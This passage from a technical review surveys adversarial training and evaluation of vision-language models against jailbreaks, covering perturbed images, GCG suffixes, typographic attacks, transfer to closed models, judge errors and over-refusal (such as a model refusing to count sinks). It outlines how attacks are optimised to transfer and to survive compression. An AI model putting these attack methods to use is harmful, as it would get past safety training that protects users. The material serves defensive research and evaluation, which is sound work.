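An older line of work trains only the vision encoder. Robust CLIP, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA and many other models, so that perturbed images produce nearly the same features as clean ones:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{org}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

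Here $\phi$ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{org}$ is the frozen original, so the encoder can't lower the loss by giving all images similar embeddings. The method needs no harmful requests, refusals or language model, and the finished encoder can replace the original in any model built on it. However, the training makes the encoder somewhat worse at describing clean images.

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, reduce that loss by bringing a language model into the training. Despite the name, their method has no connection with ADPO. They attach the encoder to a small language model with 450 million parameters and have it describe each image twice, once clean and once perturbed. A DPO loss then makes the first description more likely for the clean image and the second less likely for the perturbed one. A further loss trains the model to give the clean description even when it sees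 the perturbed image. Only the encoder's weights change, and afterwards it goes into LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 500 images per task, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Liu and colleagues report:

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions about text in images, clean | Questions about text in images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
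| Robust CLIP | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 |

The caption scores measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The new encoder performs nearly as well as the original on clean images, but it loses more than half of its caption score when attacked with perturbations twice as large as those it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA print five chosen sentences, such as a false medical diagnosis, by optimising 20 images per sentence over 10,000 steps. They succeeded every time with the original encoder, 3% of the time with Robust CLIP and never with their own encoder. None of these tests measured whether the model would refuse a harmful request. Although an encoder can keep a perturbation from distorting the language model's input, it can't make the model refuse a request that arrives clearly, as typed text or as legible words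 in a picture. When Lu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on JailBreakV-28K, which contains mostly such requests, Robust CLIP lowered average attack success only from 45.2% to 43.8%.

Lu and colleagues argue that training the projector works better. With typographic images, attacks on LLaVA succeeded 36% of the time without a defence, 34% with Robust CLIP and 4% after projector training. For generated pictures related to the request, the figures were 32%, 25% and 16%. But these images contain no computed perturbations, so the comparison doesn't test either method on the kind of attack it trains against. Projector training also stops typographic attacks almost completely, which is odd because its loss includes no refusals. One possible reason is that a projector trained to ignore small differences passes on less of the fine detail that makes lettering readable.

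The language model must be trained too, because it writes the refusals. Training it alone, on text, gives partial protection. Yin and colleagues attached vision encoders to language models trained with CAT, the text method that perturbs embeddings. Typographic attacks on these models succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with 35% without a defence. SafeMLLM also trains the projector, and none of the same attacks succeeded against it. E²AT trains both parts as well, but in that paper's tests typographic attacks succeeded 18% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. A robust encoder could be added to either method, since it addresses a different part of the problem, but none of these papers reports trying this.

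### How far attack success fell

Each paper used its own tests and judge of what counts as harmful, so the rows below show how much each method improved a model but can't be used to rank the methods. SafeMLLM's figures are averages over six models, and the others are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Attack | Test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMLLM | One image for all requests | 100 per model | 64.0% | 1.5% |
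| SafeMLLM | GCG suffix | 100 per model | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| SafeMLLM | AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts | 100 per model | 81.2% | 0.2% |
| SafeMLLM | Typographic image | 50 per model | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| ADPO | Separate image for each request | 200 | 84.0% | 0.5% |
| ADPO | One image for all requests | 200 | 64.5% | 5.0% |
| E²AT | Five kinds of attack from JailBreakV-28K | Benchmark of 28,000 | 45.2% | 5.4% |

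Yin and colleagues also tested two other image attacks. Across all six attacks and six models, 12 of 3,312 attempts succeeded against SafeMLLM, nine of them with the universal image. Ordinary safety training did much worse under the same attacks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuning on VLGuard raised the universal image's success rate from 75% to 88% and the GCG suffix's from 62% to 79%, though it lowered both on the 13-billion-parameter version.

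ADPO also reduced attack success on LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 48.5% to 0% for images optimised for each request and from 56.2% to 8.4% for text jailbreaks paired with images. Using the robust reference without the adversarial loss reduced the success of those text jailbreaks further, to 2.4%, so combining ADPO's two parts doesn't always work better than using one alone.

Lu and colleagues call their average for E²AT weighted, but it equals the plain mean of the five success rates. On LLaVA-1.5, these rates vary widely, from 0% for two of the attacks to 18% for typographic images. They are also unstable. In a second table with the same model, training attacks and accuracy, the rates are 7% for typographic images and 27% for generated pictures, compared with 18% and 0% in the main results. The mean is similar in both tables, so E²AT probably removes most of the successes on this benchmark, but the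 individual rates are too inconsistent to show which attacks it stops best.

### What the training costs in usefulness

The clearest loss is in ADPO. After training, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 29.9 to 24.2 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of 217 open questions about images, and from 59.5 to 48.2 on LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions. Its score on a multiple-choice benchmark rose from 32.7 to 33.7, so a developer who tested only with multiple choice would have missed the damage. The 24.2 may be slightly too high, since Weng and colleagues used MM-Vet to choose the weight $\alpha$.

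Most of the drop in the MM-Vet score comes from the robust reference. The adversarial loss alone left the score at 28.9, the same as ordinary DPO, while the robust reference alone lowered it to 23.3. The adversarial part had a smaller effect on LLaVA-1.6, whose score fell from 43.1 to 38.3 with ordinary DPO and to 37.6 with ADPO. On LLaVA-Bench, however, ADPO scored 50.9, eight points below ordinary DPO.

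After training with SafeMLLM, five of the six models scored higher on MM-Vet, with changes ranging from −0.7 to +3.5 points across all six. Training against attacks shouldn't make a model better at describing pictures, so the gains may have another cause. On InstructBLIP-13B, the score for language generation rose from 10.4 to 26.1, probably because the model learned a fuller style of answer from the 500 ordinary examples, which come from LLaVA's instruction data. This gain could conceal a loss from the adversarial training. Training the same model on the 500 examples without any attacks would separate the two effects, but Yin and colleagues don't report such a run.

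The ordinary examples are also essential to keeping the models useful. Without the utility loss, InstructBLIP-13B's score for helpfulness and accuracy on 100 ordinary questions fell from 7.34 to 1.97 out of 10, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 6.81 to 2.10. Both had learned to refuse almost anything. When asked how many sinks were in a bathroom, one replied that it had to prioritise safety and couldn't give the number. LLaVA's score hardly changed, at 7.29 compared with 7.45, perhaps because its language model already had safety training and needed less correction.

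Lu and colleagues report that E²AT changed accuracy on LLaVA-Bench from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA, from 55.4% to 54.7% for Bunny and from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2, a third open model. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions, so three points is about two questions. The headline results for Bunny also seem to combine different stages of training. The reported accuracy of 54.7% matches the model after one pass through the data, when attacks still succeeded 5.6% of the time. The reported attack success rate of 0.2% matches the model after the second and third passes, when accuracy was 52.7% and 51.3%.

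Training on simulated attacks weakens a model's ability to read text in images more than its other abilities. Robust CLIP lowered LLaVA's score on questions about text in images by 14%, but its score on general questions by only 4%. ADPO lowered LLaVA-1.6's score on a text-reading benchmark by 13%. After SafeMLLM training, InstructBLIP-7B's reading score on MM-Vet fell from 22.6 to 13.5, although its total score hardly changed. A model that can't read a typographic attack can't follow it either, so some of the resistance to these attacks may come from reading less well. This doesn't explain all of the resistance, because with SafeMLLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B read as well as before and the success rate of typographic attacks on it still fell from 40% to zero.

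### What the training costs in computation

Yin and colleagues say that training with SafeMLLM takes about four hours on one A100. Their timings per iteration suggest that LLaVA-1.5 takes less, roughly 1.4 hours for the smaller version and 2.7 for the larger. The two versions use 30 and 57 gigabytes of GPU memory, respectively. Optimising real pixels instead of the front block would take about 18 hours on the larger version.

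The other two papers don't give training times in hours. ADPO makes two passes through its 200 harmful pairs to train the reference model and five in the preference stage, for a total of 1,400 image searches on LLaVA-1.5. In E²AT, the text attacks take the most compute. If its 20-step suffix searches use the standard number of candidates, the searches alone would take about seven hours on an A100 for one pass through the 520 requests. All of this training takes much less compute than R2D2, which took 128 GPU-hours.

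Training a robust encoder takes more compute at first but saves compute later, because the same encoder can go into several larger models. Liu and colleagues train theirs for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps for each image, and use a small language model to keep the compute for each step low.

### Attacks that the training did not include

A common objection to adversarial training is that it teaches a model to resist little beyond the attacks it trained on. ADPO's results partly support this. The version with only the adversarial loss, which perturbs images, did little better than ordinary DPO against text jailbreaks paired with images. Its attack success rate was 9.1% on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 9.6% for DPO, and 21.3% on LLaVA-1.6, compared with 27.1%. Weng and colleagues suggest that training on image perturbations may not generalise to attacks in the text.

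The robust reference was also trained only on perturbed images, though, and models that used it resisted text jailbreaks far better, with attack success rates between 0.2% and 8.4%. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that these models recognise harmful meaning wherever it appears, and cite LLaVA-1.5's internal activations as support. Before training, an attack moved harmful requests away from other harmful requests and towards harmless ones. After ADPO, attacked requests stayed near the harmful group, which they did not do after ordinary fine-tuning. A less encouraging explanation is that the models simply refuse more. Those with the robust reference also had the lowest LLaVA-Bench scores, between 47.7 and 50.9, compared with 51.6 to 58.2 for those without it.

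SafeMLLM is better evidence against the objection. It was trained without typographic images or evolved prompts like AutoDAN's, yet it stopped almost all attacks of both kinds. Its MM-Vet scores also held up, whereas general over-refusal would have lowered them. The model must have learned something from meaningless vectors that carries over to readable attacks, at least for the blunt requests that fill these benchmarks.

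In all three methods, every attacked example in the refusal loss is harmful and every ordinary example is clean, so a model could lower its loss by refusing whenever an input looks disturbed. Neither the attack tests nor the usefulness tests would detect this shortcut. Such a model would turn away a user with a noisy photograph or a garbled message and have no defence against a harmful request in clean, polite prose. Developers can prevent this with little extra work by perturbing some of the ordinary examples too and training the model to answer them normally. They could also add harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to store bleach safely, so that the model has to judge what the user is asking for.

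## Testing whether the training worked

After safety training, a measured attack success rate might fall from 80% to 2%. The model may have become hard to attack, or the test may have been too weak to find the attacks that still work. Much depends on when someone made the attacks. An image computed on the old weights may fail on the new ones simply because they have changed, while a fresh search still succeeds. A careful test goes roughly like this:

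1. Freeze the trained model, along with its system prompt and image processing, and give the tester access to all of it.
2. Choose harmful requests that the training didn't use. Send them with ordinary images and no suffix, to get a baseline.
3. Search for new images, new suffixes and combinations of the two against the trained weights. Run the same searches on the untrained model, to check that the attack code works.
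4. Replay public benchmarks and attacks made on other models.
5. Have people check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts.
6. Measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, with and without attacks.

Testing a model with GCG can take more computation than training it did. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes per suffix, so separate searches for 100 requests take about 33 hours on an A100. Training the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with SafeMLLM takes about 1.4 hours.

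### Fresh attacks and replayed ones

Yin and colleagues rerun their white-box attacks on each trained model. They optimise one universal image for 100 steps and one 32-token suffix for 500 GCG steps, each on 25 requests, then test each on 100 other requests. AutoDAN evolves a separate prompt for each request.

Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only use the model's public interface. They test E²AT on JailBreakV-28K, whose 20,000 text attacks and 8,000 image attacks predate the model. This reasonably simulates customers who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it provides no evidence of how well the model resists someone who uses its trained weights to compute a new attack.

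VLGuard, the safety dataset without adversarial training, illustrates how much this matters. Yin and colleagues obtained these results on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Attack | Computed on the tested model? | Before VLGuard | After VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic images | No | 40% | 2% |
| Generated pictures with harmful keywords | No | 21.6% | 0% |
| Universal image optimised for derogatory sentences | Yes | 42.5% | 10% |
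| Universal image optimised for compliant openings | Yes | 75% | 88% |
| GCG suffix | Yes | 62% | 79% |
| AutoDAN prompts | Yes | 89% | 81% |

VLGuard almost eliminated the two ready-made attacks, but an optimised image still succeeded 88% of the time. Lu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0% for VLGuard and 1% for E²AT on MM-SafetyBench, the source of the generated pictures in the table. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen VLGuard and skipped adversarial training.

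The tests of SafeMLLM have gaps too. Both optimised-image attacks use one image for all requests, but Weng and colleagues found that a separate image for each request worked better on untrained LLaVA models. The attacks are also standard ones, rerun without adapting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences in 2025, criticise this practice and argue that testers should design attacks around the defence. For SafeMLLM, such an attack could aim for an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, since the training concentrates on the opening.

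### When the search fails

Even a fresh white-box attack can fail because its optimiser gets stuck. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called one common cause "obfuscated gradients". A defence may make the gradient tiny, noisy or misleading without removing the inputs that fool the model. PGD then makes no progress, and the defence looks strong until someone attacks it in another way.

The simplest check is to search for longer and from more random starting points. If the success rate is still rising at the last step, the test ended too early. 16-bit arithmetic can also weaken the search by rounding a small gradient to zero, so that PGD leaves that pixel unchanged.

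Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how much a stronger attack can change the result. They tested LLaVA with various encoders on describing images and answering questions. Their basic attack ran for 100 steps in 16-bit arithmetic and used a single reference answer. The stronger one used several reference answers, then used 32-bit arithmetic to attack the images that had withstood the earlier attempts. At the same perturbation budget of 8/255, LLaVA with Robust CLIP had an average caption score of 39.0 under the basic attack and 13.0 under the stronger one.

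The stronger attack also revealed a difference between two encoders. Under the basic attack, Robust CLIP and an encoder with large-scale adversarial pretraining scored almost the same on questions about images, at 25.9% and 25.8%. Under the stronger attack, Robust CLIP scored 14.2% and the other encoder scored 21.3%.

Trying a different loss is just as important. The two universal images in the VLGuard table were both white-box attacks with no limit on the perturbation, but one succeeded 10% of the time and the other 88%. They had different target text, and the weaker image was optimized for 5,000 steps and the stronger one for 100. A tester who tried only the weaker image would have thought VLGuard fairly robust. Useful alternatives include targeting a full harmful answer, using a contrastive loss that also makes the refusal less likely, and targeting openings worded differently from those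 in training.

Larger budgets provide a check that follows from the mathematics. If $\ell(\delta)$ is the log-probability of the harmful target and $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_1} \ell(\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_2} \ell(\delta)$$

because the larger set contains every image in the smaller one. Success should therefore rise with the budget, or at least not fall. Malik and colleagues counted toxic outputs from LLaVA when they paired adversarial images with harmful prompts:

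| Version of LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP encoder | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| Robust CLIP encoder | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Large-scale robust encoder plus adversarial training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

With the original encoder, the number of toxic outputs fell as the budget grew, so at least some of the searches missed more effective images within their budget. With Robust CLIP, toxic outputs were less than half the undefended count at the smallest budget, but exceeded it at the largest. A test at 16/255 alone would have made this encoder look much better. Testers can avoid misleading drops in the count by starting each larger search from the best image found at the smaller budget.

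An attack on an image classifier should succeed 100% of the time if there is no limit on how much it can change the image, since the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else. But a language model might refuse a typed request whatever image comes with it, so the 0% success rate of an unlimited image attack on SafeMLLM could be genuine. One way to check is to use the same search to try to make the trained model produce a harmless sentence. If that fails too, the 0% is probably due to a weak optimiser.

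Transferred attacks should not succeed more often than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can always try an image made on another model and keep it if it works. If transferred images succeed 20% of the time and the white-box search succeeds only 5% of the time, the search has missed attacks that are known to exist.

Some systems also add random noise to images before the model reads them. This makes each gradient partly random, so the attacker should average the loss over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues found that this noise protected an ordinary LLaVA model even against attacks that used this averaging, but not against attackers with full knowledge who adapted to it.

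### What a small test can rule out

When no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A similar calculation covers tests with one success:

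| Result | Example | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | SafeMLLM on LLaVA, image for derogatory sentences | 7.2% |
| 0 of 50 | SafeMLLM, typographic images | 5.8% |
| 1 of 50 | VLGuard, typographic images | 9.1% |
| 0 of 100 | SafeMLLM, GCG suffix | 3.0% |
| 1 of 200 | ADPO on LLaVA-1.5, separate images | 2.3% |

These limits are too optimistic for universal attacks. The 100 attempts with SafeMLLM's GCG suffix all use the same suffix, so they measure how well that suffix works across requests, not how often a search finds a good one. If one search in five would find a suffix that works on many requests, a single search would miss it 80% of the time. The tester should repeat the whole search with different random starts and report both the best and the average result.

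A larger benchmark reduces only the sampling error, which is about a quarter of a percentage point with 28,000 attempts and a success rate of 5.4%. The benchmark still doesn't include attacks optimised against the trained model.

### One try or a hundred

Attack success rates usually average over single attempts, but an attacker who fails can try again. They need only one useful answer and can usually recognise it when it comes. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each independent try, the share of $N$ requests that the attacker breaks within $k$ tries is

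$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 3% on a single try. If every request has the same 3% chance on each try, 20 tries break 46% of requests and 100 tries break 95%. If the attack always works on 3% of requests and never on the rest, 100 tries still break only 3%. Telling these cases apart requires testing each request repeatedly. The suffix generator SALSA came close to the first case on Llama-2-13B-Chat.

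Test attacks should vary as a real attacker's would, with new random starts, different images and freshly sampled answers. Repeating one prompt gives no new information when the model is set to always give its most likely answer.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless answers as harmful, then with 100 independent tries per request it will report a success on 87% of requests, even if the model never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how these false positives can make attacks that generate many candidates look better than they are. People should therefore read the answers that the judge counts as successes, at least when there are few enough. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

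### Judges that make mistakes

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak tested on two older Claude models. The jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

Yin and colleagues use GPT-4 Turbo as their judge and instruct it to count detailed harmful content as a success, even with disclaimers, and a bare promise to help as a failure. Lu and colleagues use judges based on LLaVA, the same family as one of the models they test, so judge and model may make the same mistakes.

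Disclaimers can mislead automated judges, which is a particular problem after safety training. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers, then tested whether the judges could be fooled. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text flipped the verdicts of general chat models used as judges in 57% to 100% of cases, and adding a single refusal sentence at the start flipped 39% to 88%. Safety training teaches models to begin with such sentences, so a model that learned to apologise and then comply could appear much safer than it is.

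A classifier trained specifically to detect harmful answers resisted the framing much better, with at most 6.7% of verdicts flipped. But when the researchers used GCG against the classifier's own weights, they flipped 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts. Testers who optimise attacks against a judge's score therefore need a second judge that plays no part in the search.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall, and correcting success rates for precision. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge reports. Precision depends on how often the model complies, so a developer can't measure it before training and reuse it afterwards. Let $t$ be the judge's recall, $f$ the share of harmless answers it calls harmful, and $q$ the measured success rate. The true rate is then

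$$p = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If the model really complies 60% of the time, the judge flags 54.8% of answers, and nearly all of those flags are correct. If training lowers the true rate to 1%, the judge flags 2.9%, and about two thirds of those flags are false. The formula recovers the true rate in both cases if $t$ and $f$ haven't changed. But they may well change because training alters how the model writes, so people need to label a sample of the trained model's own answers.

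Judges that look at images can also be misled by small changes to those images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, asked multimodal models to give 750 unsafe images safety ratings out of 100. Perturbing the images by up to 8/255 raised the average rating from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, from 27.9 to 83.3 with a short scoring prompt. With a more detailed safety policy in the prompt, the rating rose from 11.2 to 54.9. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the unaltered unsafe images an average of 78.1 with the short prompt, so it was a poor judge even without an attack.

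These judges rated pictures, while a jailbreak judge rates a written answer, so the figures don't apply directly. The risk is still easy to avoid, because the tester already knows the harmful request, including any words hidden in the image, and can give the judge that request and the answer as text. If the judge needs the picture, the tester should provide the clean version.

### Measuring over-refusal

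A model that refuses everything, or produces only gibberish, has an attack success rate of zero. It therefore helps to sort responses to harmful requests into harmful answers, coherent refusals and everything else.

Usefulness benchmarks detect over-refusal only if they contain the kinds of questions the model has started to refuse. MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench contain mostly ordinary questions about pictures, so a model could refuse every question about medicines or knives and lose few points. Accuracy scores also count refusals and wrong answers the same way, although the two problems need different fixes.

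A better test crosses two kinds of request with two kinds of input:

| | Clean input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Should refuse (baseline without an attack) | Should refuse (attack success rate) |
| Harmless request | Should answer (ordinary over-refusal) | Should answer (refusal triggered by the disturbance) |

The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and some with text in the image, such as a photographed medicine label. Testers can also attach perturbed images and suffixes from successful attacks to harmless questions. If the model answers 98% of these questions without the attacks and 40% with them, it has learned to refuse altered inputs.

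If testers ask the same harmless questions before and after training, they can count the answers that turned into refusals, which makes small changes easier to see. A small sample can still miss a problem, because zero refusals in 100 questions is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 3%, which is high for a product people use every day.

Developers should also test models on photographs with ordinary defects. Malik and colleagues simulated fog at five levels of severity and compared LLaVA's caption scores at the mildest and the worst. The score fell by 14% with the original CLIP encoder and by 84% with Robust CLIP. With Gaussian noise, the falls were 34% and 56%. Robust CLIP handled heavy JPEG compression slightly better than the original, but it scored lower (77.1 against 86.4) on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture. A count of refusals would miss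 this damage, because a wrong description of a foggy photograph isn't a refusal.

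## How closely simulated attacks match real ones

A model may resist every attack its developer generates and still give in to people who attack it after release. Simulated attacks can be faithful to those people's attacks in two senses. One is resemblance: whether a real attacker would have the same access to the model, send the same form of input by the same route, and want the same thing. The other is protection: whether training on simulated attacks makes real ones succeed less often. Protection is a difference between two attack success rates:

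$$\text{protection} = \mathrm{ASR}_{real}(\theta_{plain}) - \mathrm{ASR}_{real}(\theta_{sim})$$

Let $\theta_{sim}$ be the weights after training on simulated attacks, and $\theta_{plain}$ the weights after training on the same requests and refusals without any attacks. The baseline is $\theta_{plain}$ rather than an untrained model because refusal examples improve safety somewhat on their own, and that improvement would otherwise be attributed to the attacks.

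A simulated attack does not have to be realistic for training on it to protect a model, and realism does not guarantee protection. SafeMLLM's free vectors do not correspond to any input a user can send, yet the models trained on them refused every typographic attack in the tests. ADPO's perturbed images are what an attacker with access to the model's weights would compute, but training on them in a single stage gave LLaVA-1.5 almost no protection against text jailbreaks.

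### Attackers with and without the weights

For an open-weight model, the simulation gives the attacker the same access a real one has, because anyone can download the weights and run the same search the developer ran. But real attackers can also force the opening of an answer, remove any filters, or fine-tune the model, all of which the simulation leaves out. Someone with a GPU may use these methods instead of optimising an image. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, cite earlier findings that even fine-tuning on harmless text weakens a language model's safety training.

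An attacker targeting a closed model has to make the image on another model and hope it transfers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on more than 40 open multimodal models, including 18 they built themselves. The models differed in their vision encoders, language models and training data. For each attack, the researchers optimised one image to make harmful answers likely across a set of requests, then showed it to the other models with new requests. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and how useful the answers were, and compared each optimised image with its starting image.

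In one study, researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for after fewer than 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. The researchers then optimised single images against groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it, and took about as many steps to optimise as an image for one model.

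They found partial transfer in two cases, both between very close relatives:

- Three models started from the same weights as the attacked model and trained on the same data plus some more. The image raised their harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.
- The other targets were later versions of the attacked model itself. An image made after one pass through the training data worked less and less well as training went on. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

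Attacking eight closely related models at once gave nearly the highest possible scores on most of the other related models. The attack did not transfer at all to the one exception, a model whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that how image features enter the language model matters a great deal for transfer.

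These exceptions matter because many products are fine-tuned versions of public models. An attacker who guesses the base model can optimise against it and against other public models derived from it, so keeping the final weights secret may protect less than the general result suggests. Developers who store training images can use the second exception to measure how quickly those images go out of date.

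### Transfer before and after that study

Text attacks seemed to transfer better than image attacks. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes made on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, though Schaeffer and colleagues point to later work that questions this. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024), Chen, Han and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,445 harmful questions, including GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They found that visual jailbreaks transferred less well than textual ones, and that GPT-4V resisted attacks better than the open models did. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

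Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images transfer badly because the optimiser has too many to choose from. There are roughly $10^{100}$ possible 20-token suffixes but about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used, so an optimiser can easily find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or even of eight. If so, restricting the search should help. They also say that a different optimisation method might have changed their results.

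Cui and colleagues restrict it in two ways. At every step they rotate, rescale and move the pattern at random on a blank background, so it has to work in all these positions. They also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Leaving out some details, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(x))\big] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

where $T$ is the random transformation. Along one row of pixels, the speckle 0, 8, 0, 8 has a penalty of 24, while the single edge 0, 0, 8, 8 has a penalty of 8. The search therefore favours shapes over speckle. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ also rewards answers close in meaning to the compliant target, so the attack doesn't depend on one exact wording.

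Cui and colleagues optimised images on a single open model and report better transfer than earlier gradient attacks achieved. They tested the images on other open models and three small commercial ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). The results are evidence against treating the earlier failures to transfer as a general rule, but they are little evidence about the strongest current models. The images tend to contain recognisable letters or shapes, whereas published training recipes mostly use faint noise. If visible structure is characteristic of images that transfer, developers of closed models who follow those recipes have been simulating the wrong kind of image.

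More striking numbers come from Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. They compute a perturbation of at most 8/255 using only CLIP, the public encoder, and never touch the target model. GPT-4 judged the attack successful 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 68.9% on Gemini and 35.7% on ERNIE, Baidu's model. However, when a benchmark has no picture for a request, they start from one generated from the request itself. A picture of the harmful subject may do some of the work before anyone perturbs it, and their own controls on MiniGPT-4 suggest that it does:

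| Image sent with the request | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Starting picture, unaltered | 45.0% |
| Starting picture with random noise | 46.0% |
| Starting picture with the full attack | 60.0% |

The attack succeeds 60% of the time, but the success rate is already 45% without the perturbation. If the attacker uses a different public encoder, SigLIP, the success rate is 50%, a gain of only five points. Judges disagreed by nearly as much as the 15 points the perturbation adds. When the paper checked a set of answers with other judges, two language models counted 65% and 68% as successes, and a majority of five people counted 77%. The paper reports no such controls for the commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the 52.3% success rate on GPT-4o comes from the perturbation. In the same comparison, a typographic attack that needs no gradients succeeded 47.5% of the time on GPT-4o.

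Schaeffer and colleagues had raised the same complaint about a 2024 study by Niu and colleagues that claimed transfer. The study counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success and gave no baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the requests it showcased to the same LLaVA model without an image, they got almost the same harmful answer. They also saw success rates move by about ten points in either direction from random sampling alone.

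For closed models, there is only weak evidence that faint perturbations transfer a jailbreak from one model to another. However, the images that Shahgir and colleagues made on public encoders did make current commercial models describe the wrong picture. An attacker who could turn a wrong description into a harmful answer would have a method that these jailbreak studies mostly didn't test.

### What happens to an image on the way to the model

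In training, a perturbed image goes straight from the optimiser into the vision encoder. A real one has to become a file first. The website or app may then compress it, shrink it or crop it before the model receives anything. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, measured how two image attacks on the open model Qwen-VL survive such processing, using the requests in JailbreakBench, a set of 100. One attack was a standard baseline and the other a stronger method of their own:

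| Change to the attacked image | Baseline attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| JPEG compression, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| Slight blur (3 × 3 pixels) | 8% | 9% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 7% | 10% |
| Cropping to the central 90% | 9% | 7% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 6% | 85% |
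| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 6% | 16% |

JPEG compression at quality 90, which most people wouldn't notice, stopped nearly all attacks of both types. The 5% or 6% that still succeeded may be no more than the rate with an ordinary picture, which the table doesn't include.

Random noise with σ = 0.02 weakened neither attack, even though it moves a typical pixel value by about five levels out of 255, so the size of the change can't be what determines whether an attack survives. The attacks probably survived because random noise leaves the computed pattern in place, while compression, blurring and resizing smooth away the fine differences between neighbouring pixels that make up the pattern. The brightness results fit this explanation less well, because making everything 10% brighter keeps the pattern but ruined the baseline attack and barely hurt the stronger one. The margins of error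 in the table match what 100 requests would give, so they don't account for variation across images or models.

It would be a mistake to conclude that compression is a defence. Neither attack in the table was optimised to survive it. An attacker who expects processing can include it in the search and maximise the average over the transformations $T$ that a product might apply:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid T(x_{img}+\delta),\, x_{txt})\big]$$

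Cui and colleagues already do this for rotation, scale and position. Compression is slightly harder because its rounding leaves no useful gradient, but a smooth approximation of the rounding provides one.

It makes sense for developers to run the product's own image processing inside the inner loop for some of the training images. This adds little computation compared with a pass through the language model. Perturbations that wouldn't survive an upload can still be useful training examples, since they are harder to resist than the attacks the model will face in use. But if training contains only those, the model isn't trained on the smoother, larger patterns that do survive. Embedding perturbations bypass image processing altogether. With open weights, perturbations don't have to survive the product's processing, because the attacker controls that step too and can feed the model exact pixel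 values.

### Why nonsense suffixes are easy to filter

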